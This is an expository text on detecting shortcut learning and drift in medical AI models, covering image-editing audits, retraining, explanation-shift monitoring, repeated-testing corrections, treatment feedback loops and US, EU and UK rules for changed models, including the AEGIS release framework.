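The average rose by 0.3, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.59, so the new data probably increased reliance on the marker. If the margin was 0.5, the auditor can't say that the increase is acceptable, because the whole interval has to lie within the margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to pass, since a small reference set or a couple of seeds would nearly always produce that result.

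A hospital uses one trained model, not the average of five. If its current model has an effect of 1.4 and the candidate has 2.1, the increase for its patients is 0.7, even if much of it is due to the seed. The developer can use repeated runs to test whether the new data caused a change, and seed variation counts as noise only in that comparison. To decide whether to release a particular model, the auditor has to compare it directly with the one it would replace, and the uncertainty then comes from the number of cases in the reference set. The developer can also take advantage of seed variation by releasing the run that relies least on the marker, after confirming the choice on cases that were not used to make it.

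The margin of acceptable change should depend on how a change would affect patients. For example, an increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises a patient's predicted probability from 8% to 12.5%, which crosses a 10% threshold. An auditor can add various amounts to the marker's effect, count how many patients in the reference set would cross the threshold, and ask clinicians how many they would accept. In an illustration by Ciaperoni and colleagues, an assistant recommends urgent care in 90% of suitable cases before an update and 20% after it, and the threshold for a notable change is 50 percentage points. A hospital would want a much tighter margin, because a 50-point margin would allow a fall from 90% to 45%.

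### Retraining to remove a shortcut

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to change the evidence it relies on, for example to stop it from using the portable marker. In the toy model, fine-tuning on images with the marker erased does not change the marker's weight. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input, so if the marker is always absent, its input is always 0 and the weight stays at 1.5. The model will still rely on the marker as much as before when a real X-ray has one. Pasting markers onto a random half of the images and erasing them from the rest works better, because the training data then contain evidence that the marker is irrelevant.

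Developers can't paste a patient's sex onto an image in this way, so they have to change the mix of cases or the training objective. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods for doing so. In one experiment, networks learned to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays selected so that sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of cases. The team then tested the networks on the dataset's ordinary test images and on a set in which the association was reversed.

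Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often. Other methods split the embedding into one part for the diagnosis, z₁, and one for sex, z₂, and minimise

classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

Here D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets its weight. D can be distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent, or an estimate of their mutual information. The adversarial method instead keeps a single embedding and trains it to prevent a classifier from predicting the patient's sex. The last column of the table shows how often a simple classifier correctly predicted sex from the part used for diagnosis, where guessing would score 50%.

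| Training method | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, association reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

After ordinary training, the network scored 0.79 on the ordinary test, which gave little sign of a problem, but it did worse than guessing when the association was reversed. Rebalancing alone restored nearly all of the lost performance. Adding distance correlation barely changed the AUROC but removed most of the information about sex. That information may be harmless while the final layer doesn't use it, but later fine-tuning could cause the network to start using it. The mutual-information method did equally well but took 52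 minutes to train, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

The benefits depended on how strong the shortcut was. In a second medical task, which used retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern, the methods clearly helped only when the pattern and the disease went together in about 90% of cases or more. All of these methods also require someone to identify the shortcut and label it in the training data. Müller and Berens studied one known shortcut at a time, and they cite the COVID-19 work by DeGrave and colleagues as a warning that a model can switch to another cue when it can no longer use the first.

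An extended toy model shows how an auditor could miss such a move. Patients X-rayed in bed often have heart-monitor leads on their chests, so the leads carry much of the same information as the marker. Suppose the original model gives the leads a small weight, and the developer then retrains it with markers pasted on at random:

| Edit | Change in log-odds before retraining | Change in log-odds after retraining |
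|---|---|---|
| Erase the marker | −1.5 | 0 |
| Erase the leads | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Erase both | −1.7 | −1.4 |
| Erase the opacity | −2.0 | −2.0 |

After the repair, the model still has most of its reliance on signs that the patient is in bed, but an auditor who repeats only the marker edit will miss this. Erasing the marker and these signs together reveals the remaining reliance. This test also works for a network that responds to either signal and so seems unaffected when only one is missing.

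The auditor should test every signal that the original screen ranked highly, especially those correlated with the one removed. A test set that reverses the marker association also helps, but only if the other bedside signals are left unchanged. If the association with the leads is reversed too, a poor score won't show which signal is responsible. To look for unlisted cues, the auditor can make counterfactual images with the new version and ask clinicians whether the differences they see have changed since the old version.

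The opacity edit belongs in the same table because a network can also lose a shortcut by becoming less responsive to everything. If erasing the opacity had changed the log-odds by only −1.0 after retraining, the developer would have removed the network's reliance on the marker but also halved its reliance on the clinical evidence. Some loss of accuracy at the original hospital is normal because the marker predicted pneumonia there. A developer who insists that the retrained model match the old AUROC at that hospital may select the version that relies on the best substitute for the marker.

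## Monitoring during use

Audits happen at planned moments, such as a transfer or a retraining. Between audits, patients, equipment and hospital practices keep changing, and a routine software update may unintentionally alter a model's predictions. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for detecting such changes in only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

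### What each stream of data can show

A hospital can follow four streams of data: inputs, outputs, attributions and outcomes. The first three are available as soon as the model runs. Outcomes arrive later, for example when a specialist confirms the diagnosis, and for some patients they never arrive. For the toy pneumonia model, these are the streams in which various changes would show up:

| Change | Inputs | Outputs | Attributions | Outcomes |
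|---|---|---|---|---|
| A field the model ignores starts to vary | Yes | No | No | No |
| The portable-scanner marker becomes more common | Yes | Usually | Yes | Only if accuracy changes |
| One signal becomes more common and another rarer | Yes | Possibly not | Yes | Only if accuracy changes |
| The marker stops going with pneumonia, but is as common as before | No | No | No | Yes |
| A software update changes the model's weights | No | Usually | Usually | Only if accuracy changes |

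Monitoring a model's inputs catches many changes, including many that don't affect its predictions. Monitoring the outputs avoids this problem but can miss changes whose effects cancel out. The outputs can also be used to estimate accuracy without labels, because a well-calibrated model's predicted risks indicate how often it is right. However, this estimate assumes that the model is still well calibrated, which is what the hospital needs to find out.

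When a model's parameters and background are fixed, its attributions depend only on the patient's data. They add no information to the inputs, but they give more weight to changes that affect the output. As after a transfer, attribution drift in an unchanged model shows only that incoming patients have different signals.

Only outcomes can reveal that a signal has lost its link to the disease. Outcomes take time to arrive, but the delay matters less when performance declines slowly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study in which four models stayed effective for over a year, then gradually got worse. Detecting a decline also depends on the measure used. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that AUROC looked stable after training, while calibration curves at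 two hospitals showed drift in the delirium and sepsis models.

### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, turned attribution drift into a statistical test. The lead author's doctoral thesis, Mougan Navarro (2025), *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, sets out the method in detail:

1. Compute attributions for patients from the original period who were not in the training data.
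2. Compute attributions for the new patients in the same way.
3. Label the first group 0 and the second group 1.
4. Train a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict this label from the attributions alone.
5. Measure the classifier's AUROC, preferably on cases held back from step 4. A score near 0.5 means that it can't tell old patients from new ones. A score well above 0.5 indicates an explanation shift.
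6. Read the classifier's weights to see which features distinguish the new patients.

Suppose the share of X-rays with a portable marker rises from 30% to 90% and nothing else changes. The marker's attribution has only two values. The higher value occurs in 90% of the new X-rays and the lower value in 70% of the old ones, so the AUROC for distinguishing new X-rays from old ones by this attribution is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8.

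The thesis includes a simulation in which a model had learned to multiply two features. In the new data, the previously uncorrelated features were slightly correlated, but each feature's own distribution was unchanged. Tests of the individual features detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but a test of the attributions did (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰).

In a similar simulation, Mougan Navarro increased the correlation in steps and checked how closely each detector's score followed it. Scores based on attributions followed it almost perfectly (0.99), those based on the model's outputs nearly as well (0.96), and those based on the raw inputs hardly at all (0.18). The comparison with raw inputs is probably unfair, because a linear classifier can't detect a changed correlation from raw values. A more flexible classifier might have closed much of the gap. On US income data into which a new social group gradually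 entered, a plain test of the inputs did about as well as the attributions (0.99 against 0.98). None of the experiments used clinical data.

Mougan Navarro also states that the method can't detect a change in the link between features and outcome if the new data have no labels. With labels, a developer can train a second model on the new data and compare its attributions with those of the first.

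### The same alarm with and without harm

Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 20% of patients have a lung opacity, whether or not they have the marker, and the share of patients with the marker rises from 30% to 90%. At both hospitals, the toy model's average predicted risk rises from 15% to 25%, and the explanation-shift detector scores 0.8.

At the first hospital, a flu epidemic has filled the wards with patients too ill to leave their beds, and 25% of them have pneumonia. At the second, the fixed scanner has broken down, but the patients are the same as before, and 15% have pneumonia. The inputs, outputs and attributions are identical at the two hospitals, so no detector that uses only these streams could identify which one has a problem, though staff could find out by phoning the radiology department.

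*ShapShift* (2026) presents a method that can narrow down the cause by tracing a change in average predictions to changes in how common particular subgroups are. In this example, it should identify a change in the proportion of patients with a marker. Its tests used non-clinical data, and it explains why the predictions changed but doesn't show whether they are now wrong.

### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

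Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) provided an early clinical example in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*. They trained a model on 40,309 visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England to predict at triage whether a patient would be admitted. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 on 37,367 later visits before the first COVID-19 lockdown to 0.826 on 4,726 visits during it.

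The team computed SHAP values for every visit and tracked them by week. SHAP values were larger overall during the pandemic because the hospital was admitting a larger share of its patients, so the team scaled the absolute values for each visit to sum to 1.

Respiration rate became more important to the model's predictions in December 2019, possibly because of the flu season, and again in March 2020. In the first weeks of the pandemic, the weekly AUROC was still within its normal range, so the attributions changed before accuracy clearly fell. The patient's recorded complaint became less important because the hospital's system had no category for COVID-19 at first, and staff used vague ones such as "unwell adult".

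During the pandemic, the AUROC fell, but precision, the share of predicted admissions that were correct, rose because the admission rate was higher. A hospital that monitored only precision would have concluded that the model was improving.

The attributions are scaled to add up to 1, so they can't all fall, which makes changes in them harder to interpret. If the complaint field becomes less informative, respiration rate's share rises even if its own effect is unchanged. The study also looked back at one known upheaval in one hospital and set no alarm threshold, so it shows that attributions can help describe a drift, but not how often they would raise an alarm in an ordinary year.

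### Do attributions change before performance falls?

Duckworth and colleagues suggested that if accuracy drops while the SHAP values stay the same, the link between the features and the outcome must have changed. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (*FMMO*, September 2026) show that stable attributions can give little reassurance. They added random noise to the inputs of models trained on non-clinical data, for tasks such as predicting reoffending and credit risk.

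With strong noise in age and race, the reoffending model's false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each. SHAP's ranking of the leading features did not reveal the problem, and age was not among the top five before or after. This doesn't quite refute the rule, since noise in recorded ages also weakens their link to the outcome. A ranking of average importance is also a crude summary, and a classifier trained on every person's full attributions might have detected the change.

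The team's own framework combines SHAP with three other checks and raises an alert if any of them detects a change. It raised an alert in all 22 tests, including some in which the AUROC barely changed. Every test involved some drift, so the study can't show whether the framework would also raise alerts without drift.

Szandala and Raczkowski (October 2026) argue in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* that attributions can give early warning of failure when a model has a fallback. This study also used no clinical data, only simulated networks of connected points and a record of Bitcoin transactions. In the simulation, the model could recognise a positive case from either of two patterns, and drift eroded one before the other. As the first pattern faded, the attributions moved to the second while the predictions stayed correct. The predictions failed only once the second pattern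 had also faded.

A medical model can have a fallback too, like the network that reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects either the rim of air or the chest drain. If the hospital gradually switched to a drain the network couldn't detect, the network's attributions would move to the rim of air, while its predictions for patients with both signs stayed the same. The alarm would then be set off by a shift towards better evidence.

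The simulated model gave sets of possible answers that should include the true one 90% of the time, and Szandala and Raczkowski counted it as failing when they no longer did. The results depended on the kind of drift:

- In four kinds of gradual drift, the attributions changed a median of 8 to 14.5 steps before failure, in streams of 130 steps. One of the four needed a second attribution measure, which the researchers added after the first had responded too late.
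- A sudden change gave no warning.
- A change in the background of the networks caused failure in all 30 runs, and the main attribution measure detected none of them.

Among models that could fall back on the second pattern alone and still classify well, the warning came 29 steps before the failure in one kind of drift. Among the others, the attributions typically moved after the failure.

On the Bitcoin data, the method gave 27 steps of warning of a drift the researchers inserted, with no false alarms in 15 control runs. It gave no warning of a real disruption in the data, caused by the closure of a darknet market. Nobody has yet shown that attributions give early warning of gradual harm that arises naturally, in medicine or elsewhere.

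### Seven hospitals in Toronto

The largest clinical test of monitoring described here, reported in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), did not use attributions. It covered 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The model used 91 inputs, mostly laboratory tests, imaging reports and administrative data, to predict every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

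The detector doesn't need outcomes. It uses a test called maximum mean discrepancy to compare the model's predictions for a group of earlier patients with those for a group of recent ones. If pairs of predictions from different groups are less alike than pairs from the same group, the distribution has changed. The team chose to apply this test to the model's predictions after trying several detectors on artificial shifts.

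The study found shifts between age groups, and for patients who came from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals, but none between the sexes. Models transferred well from academic to community hospitals but not the other way round. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but a 14-day window moved forward one day at a time showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

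The laboratory results are the most relevant to the evidence basis. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of their troponin test, which detects heart damage, the detector found no shift. At another hospital, it found shifts when doctors changed how many tests they ordered for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. Both shifts came with changes in accuracy for several groups of patients. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for respiratory diseases, and the BNP shift came with a fall of 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system. The model was evidently sensitive to ordering habits or to something that changed along with them. A detector that uses only outputs can't distinguish between these explanations, so the next step would be to edit the test results and the record of whether staff ordered them.

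The team also simulated updating the model whenever the detector found a shift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and the best version retrained on the previous 60 days of data. Longer training periods made the model overfit or lose what it had learned earlier.

During the pandemic, the updated model did better than one left unchanged. Subasri and colleagues report a gain in AUROC of 0.44, but that figure is probably an error. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to fall to 0.56 or below, and they describe no such drop. Some improvement is still plausible. They also did not report whether the updated models relied on the same signals as the original.

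### False alarms from repeated testing

A test with a 5% significance threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a hospital runs one such test a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%. With 20 weekly tests, for different features and groups of patients, it should expect 52 false alarms a year, and staff who have to investigate one every week will soon stop. A daily test at the 1% threshold preferred in the Toronto simulation would give false alarms on five or six of the simulation's 550 days on average, mostly in clusters because the windows overlap.

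The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests run every week for a year, a 5% threshold becomes about 0.005%, and the monitor will detect only large changes. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that allow for continuous monitoring. Some limit the share of alarms that are false, and others keep a running score that remains valid however often it is checked.

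A running score can be very simple. Suppose a model was wrong for 10% of patients at release, and the hospital wants to know if this has doubled. The score starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. If the error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if the hospital checks it after every patient for years. If the error rate has risen to 20%, the score will typically reach 20 after about 70 labelled cases. (This assumes that errors in different patients are independent, which a faulty scanner would violate.)

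Large samples create the opposite problem. With 50,000 patients, a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the test also needs a margin. For a performance measure M, such as AUROC, Dolin and colleagues propose testing

H₀: M(before) − M(now) ≤ τ, against H₁: M(before) − M(now) > τ

where τ is the largest loss that clinicians would accept. They run this test once a data test has found a change, then look for the subgroups most affected. They also propose testing whether correct and incorrect predictions have changed places among patients, which can happen while the average stays the same.

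The argument for explicit error rates is convincing, but this version of the test assumes that the model is fine until the data show otherwise. For a model whose failure could kill patients, it may be better to reverse the burden of proof, as when comparing retrained versions, and require regular evidence that the loss is below τ, although this needs more labels.

### When treatment changes the outcome

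If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the prediction counts as an error, even though the alert may have saved the patient's life.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as having a 40% risk of death and gives the other 900 a risk of 5%. Both figures are correct for patients who get no extra treatment. Staff then start to give the flagged patients extra treatment, which prevents half of the deaths among them.

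| | Before staff act on alerts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of all deaths that the model had flagged | 47% | 31% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Every measure of the model's performance is worse, even though the model is unchanged and 20 more patients are alive. If the treatment prevented 35 of the 40 deaths, both groups would have a death rate of 5% and the AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

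Correcting the apparent fault can cause harm. Recalibration on the new outcomes would lower the flagged patients' predicted risk from 40% to 20%. If the alert threshold is 25%, the alerts would stop and deaths in this group would return to 40.

Retraining would also change the evidence the model relies on. Suppose the model flags patients because of a high lactate. A high lactate adds 2.5 to the log-odds of death in the original data but only 1.6 in the new data, because most patients with a high lactate now receive treatment. A model retrained on the new data would rely less on lactate, even though a high lactate is still just as dangerous in an untreated patient. Subasri and colleagues mention such feedback loops among the risks of repeated updating.

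The bias can also make the model seem more accurate than it is. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to order more blood cultures, they will find more sepsis among flagged patients than among similar patients without an alert. Retraining will then strengthen the model's reliance on whatever triggered the alerts, even if it was a shortcut.

There are several possible remedies, each with a cost:

- **Run the model silently.** The software records its predictions but shows no alerts, so they can't affect treatment. This suits a new version before release. It is hard to justify for a model that is already helping patients.
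- **Withhold a few alerts at random.** This gives a fair sample of what happens without them. In the example, withholding 10 of the 100 alerts would cost two lives on average, so it is defensible only where the benefit is truly uncertain, such as close to the threshold.
- **Adjust for treatment.** Staff record each alert and what they did about it. Statisticians then give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. This fails if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons that are not in the record. Simply dropping the treated patients is worse, because those left over are probably the ones the doctors considered less ill.
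- **Use an outcome that treatment can't change.** For an image classifier, a panel can judge whether the X-ray showed pneumonia when it was taken. A model that predicts future deaths has no equivalent.

Tests that edit the input avoid the problem because they measure how the prediction responds to a signal, without requiring the patient's outcome.

### A design that can reveal a changed evidence basis

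A monitoring design for this purpose needs four parts, because each can miss changes that another would catch.

The first is a reference set that the hospital reruns after every software change, including changes to the programs that prepare the images or records. Each case should enter as the raw file, at the start of the process. The auditor compares the new predictions with the stored ones and repeats the edits from earlier audits, such as removing the marker or the opacity. A hospital that updates its model whenever a detector finds a shift, as in the Toronto simulation, needs to do this after every update.

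The auditor can't use stored images to measure the effect of a new scanner or of changed settings on an old one, so the second part is to edit recent cases periodically. Each month, for example, the auditor could draw 200 recent X-rays at random, make the same edits with the same controls, and compare the effects with those in similar reference cases. If the effect of removing the marker varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, 200 X-rays give the average to within about 0.11, which is precise enough to detect a change from 1.5 to 1.2.

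The third part is attribution drift, measured with a fixed background and separately for each subgroup. Suppose one ward with 10% of the patients starts to use portable scanners for everybody, so its share of X-rays with a marker rises from 30% to 100%. Across the whole hospital, the share rises from 30% to 37%. The explanation-shift detector scores 0.54 for the hospital, which is easy to overlook, but 0.85 within the ward. Grouping patients by diagnosis is useful for the same reason, but each additional group requires another test, so the correction for repeated testing has to cover them all.

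The fourth part is to label a sample of cases after an alarm. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing cases with uncertain predictions, since errors are common there. That could miss a shortcut, because a model that relies on a marker can make wrong predictions with high confidence. The auditor should therefore also label cases that have the suspect signal without the clinical finding, along with a random sample for estimating overall accuracy. In the toy model, patients with only a marker have a predicted risk of 18%. If 5 out of 100 such patients have pneumonia, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 2% to 11%, so 100 labels are enough to show that the prediction is too high.

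A small random sample of labelled cases is necessary even when there has been no alarm. If the marker is no longer associated with pneumonia but everything else stays the same, none of the other three parts will detect the change.

The combination of results points to the cause:

| Reference set | Edits on recent cases | Attributions of recent cases | Accuracy in labelled sample | Most likely cause |
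|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Any result | Any result | Any result | A software update changed the model or the preparation of its inputs |
| Same | Changed | Usually changed | Any result | New equipment or settings changed how the model responds to the signals |
| Same | Same | Changed | Same | Different patients are arriving, and the model still works for them |
| Same | Same | Changed | Worse | A signal has become more or less common for reasons unrelated to the disease |
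| Same | Same | Same | Worse | A signal's link to the outcome has changed, or treatment has altered the outcomes |

The auditor can distinguish between the two explanations in the last row by comparing patients who received an alert with those who didn't. Treatment prompted by alerts lowers the model's apparent accuracy only in the first group. If the marker no longer indicates the same risk, the predictions will also be wrong for patients who have the marker but whose predicted risk was too low to trigger an alert.

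## Rules for releasing and watching a changed model

A hospital that finds a fault in a commercial model usually needs the manufacturer to fix it, and the regulator decides what the manufacturer must show first. Legislators wrote most device law for products that stay the same after approval, so a significant change has normally required another application. The US and EU now let manufacturers get some changes approved in advance.

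### The US change control plan

In the US, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its application to sell the device. The current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan contain three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
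3. an assessment of their impact

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. The changes have to be specific and keep the device within its intended use. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain a pneumonia detector every year on X-rays from newer scanners, but not to turn it into a fracture detector.

A manufacturer can complete all three parts of the plan with performance figures and a risk assessment, without showing which signals the model relies on before or after a change. For example, versions A and B of the toy pneumonia model perform equally well at the original hospital, but B relies more on the portable-scanner marker. A plan that sets limits only on performance would allow B to replace A. However, a manufacturer may add an image-editing test to its validation methods, and it would then have to meet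 the limits it set for that test.

The rules for monitoring a model after release are less settled. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising this guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI.

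In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which could include vision-language models. It explores testing these devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors, first with benchmarks and then with evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the paper is not policy. The article adds that monitoring may need to cover the foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, often another company's, on which the manufacturer builds its product. If that company updates the foundation model, the evidence the product relies on could change even though the manufacturer has changed nothing.

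More than 500 comments on the paper had arrived by November, with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

### Two laws in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect evidence throughout a device's life and show that its benefits still justify its risks. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

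Article 43(4) of the AI Act resembles the US plan. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale. A change doesn't count as substantial if the manufacturer determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that it is still unclear which other changes count as substantial.

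The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to medical devices yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, set the start date at 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that the political deal behind the amendment also included a mechanism to limit AI Act requirements where device law already covers similar ground.

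A device sold before August 2028 falls under the AI Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. In April, before the amendment passed, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted a member of the European Parliament who called this kind of exemption a loophole that encourages companies to rush products to market. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason not to update an old model, because retraining it to remove a shortcut might count as a significant change and bring the device under the Act.

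Neither law specifically requires evidence of which signals a model relies on. The closest provision is Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it properly. A manufacturer might try to satisfy this requirement with a saliency map beside each prediction, even though such maps often fail to show what the model used.

### Unanswered questions in the UK

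The UK still regulates medical AI mainly under rules from 2002. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers test their products against those rules. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) collects the developers' accounts, which are not MHRA policy.

Octopath, software from University College London, counts cells in tissue slides. Its developers could not tell whether correcting the model for a new stain would be a significant change that requires recertification. At their workshop, regulators, laboratory bodies and patient groups discussed a model whose sensitivity was about 91%, just above the required 90%, but whose results varied noticeably from week to week. They agreed that instability is worth monitoring even when a model meets its requirement, but did not agree on how to define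 instability.

The company Panakeia notes that no rule requires any specific measure of explainability. No outside body oversees monitoring of the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers certify themselves.

### What adverse-event reports miss

The FDA has authorised more than 1,400 AI devices since 1995 and relies partly on a database of adverse events to detect problems after release. Babic, Cohen and colleagues reviewed 943 adverse events across 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, little more than one per device, and judged the system insufficient for assessing safety and effectiveness (*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, 2025).

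The low count isn't reassuring, because neither a gradual loss of accuracy nor a switch from relying on the lungs to relying on the scanner marker is a reportable event. Few manufacturers appear to make up for this with their own monitoring. In a review that Dolin and colleagues cite, only 9% of registered tools had a plan for detecting changes.

### AEGIS

AEGIS is an attempt to turn the US and EU rules into steps a manufacturer can run on a computer. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, who work mainly at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, released it as a preprint in March 2026. The system has three modules:

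- **Data.** Each new case goes first into a "drifting" set, which tests the model on the latest patients, and then into the training set. A separate "golden" set never changes and is never used for training.
- **Monitoring.** The software calculates performance, fairness and drift.
- **Decision.** The software compares the results with limits set in advance and makes one of four decisions about the new version.

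It checks the decisions in this order:

| Decision | Main trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Performance on the golden set is below a safety floor | No release |
| Clinical review | Performance is close to the floor, or clearly worse than the first approved version's | Experts must check the new version |
| Conditional approval | Moderate drift, or a low score for fairness or explainability | Release with closer monitoring |
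| Approve | None of the above | Release |

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use does badly on the latest patients, or if those patients differ greatly from earlier ones. The alarm means that this version is at risk. If the decision is "Approve", a replacement is ready. "Reject" with an alarm is the worst result because there is no replacement.

#### Sepsis and brain tumours

The team first tried AEGIS on a sepsis model, using records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital, with 4,067 of them in the golden set. The safety floor was a sensitivity of 0.65. After several rounds with ordinary data, they introduced problems:

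| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Same hospital again | 0.702 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Same hospital again | 0.824 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted values and labels | 0.428 | Reject | Yes |

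The approval in round 8 looks like a mistake. The first approved version had a sensitivity of 0.723, and a drop of more than 0.015 should lead to clinical review. Round 7 went to review for a drop of 0.021, yet round 8 passed with a drop of 0.026.

The drift limits also have a gap. The drift score is the share of monitored inputs whose distribution has changed. A score of 0.30 to 0.70 leads to conditional approval, and a score above 0.90 triggers the alarm, so a score of 0.80 leads to neither.

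The second test used real differences between patients. The model outlined brain tumours on MRI scans, and the Dice score measured how well its outline overlapped with an expert's (1 is perfect). On 200 golden scans from treated patients, the score rose to 0.742 as the training data grew, then fell to 0.698 as the team added more scans taken before surgery. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because each scored lower than the released one, although all scored above the safety floor of 0.676.

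Whether it was right to reject these versions depends on which patients the hospital treats, since they still scored at least 0.90 on new scans from before surgery. The rule also doesn't account for chance. The first rejected version in this group scored only 0.019 below the released one, on 200 scans.

Afdideh and colleagues call their limits illustrative and did no clinical evaluation. Their tests show that software can apply such rules, but not that the rules lead to good decisions for patients.

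#### Would AEGIS detect a changed evidence basis?

AEGIS could only indirectly detect a change in the evidence a model relies on. Its explainability score measures how concentrated SHAP values are in the top few features, and Afdideh and colleagues suggest that a drop in this score could trigger conditional approval. But different features can produce the same concentration. At the toy model's original hospital, where half the patients have each signal, the leading signal gets 57% of the total attribution in both versions, even though it is the opacity in version A and the marker in version B. Because the two versions also perform equally well, AEGIS would approve the change.

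The sepsis model is another example of what performance limits can miss. Its inputs included the length of the intensive care stay and summaries of measurements from the whole stay, which could include some taken after sepsis began. A model like this can't give early warning, yet its AUROC was above 0.9 and AEGIS approved it eight times. The team chose this design only to demonstrate the system and notes that clinical use would require a defined prediction time.

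### Adding an intervention test

AEGIS already has much of what an intervention test needs, including a fixed set of cases, limits set in advance and a first approved version for comparison. The manufacturer would have to add edited copies of the golden cases, some without the marker and some without the opacity, along with control edits. The decision module could then apply rules like these (the limits are invented, and effects are in log-odds):

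| Result for the new version | Decision |
|---|---|
| The opacity has less than half the effect it had in the first approved version | Reject |
| The marker's effect may have risen by more than 0.3, judging by the upper end of the 95% interval | Clinical review |
| Both effects are within the limits, but a signal nobody had listed now ranks high in the attributions | Conditional approval |
| None of the above | Leave the decision to the other AEGIS checks |

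Version B would go to clinical review because the marker's effect rises from 1.5 to 2.0. For the alarm, the hospital or manufacturer would make the same edits to recent X-rays and run them through the version in use.

Each updated model has to be compared with the first approved version as well as the latest one. If every update could raise the marker's effect by 0.3, five updates could double it from 1.5 to 3.0 without breaking the limit. The first version also needs a full audit, because comparing later versions with it would not reveal a shortcut it already had.

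A US manufacturer could write the edits and limits into its change control plan, so that the FDA could review them before any retraining.

### What a hospital can test without the weights

Manufacturers protect their designs, so hospitals rarely have access to a commercial model's parameters and can't use probes or ablations. Editing tests require only submitting an image and reading the result. The hospital needs to see the predicted probability, because a change from 40% to 12% is invisible if the software reports only whether the risk is above 10%. A purchase contract should therefore provide access to the predicted probabilities, permit test images and require notice of every update.

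Manufacturers can have similar problems with their suppliers. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many generative AI devices use another company's foundation model, and that device manufacturers have limited information about its training data or architecture.

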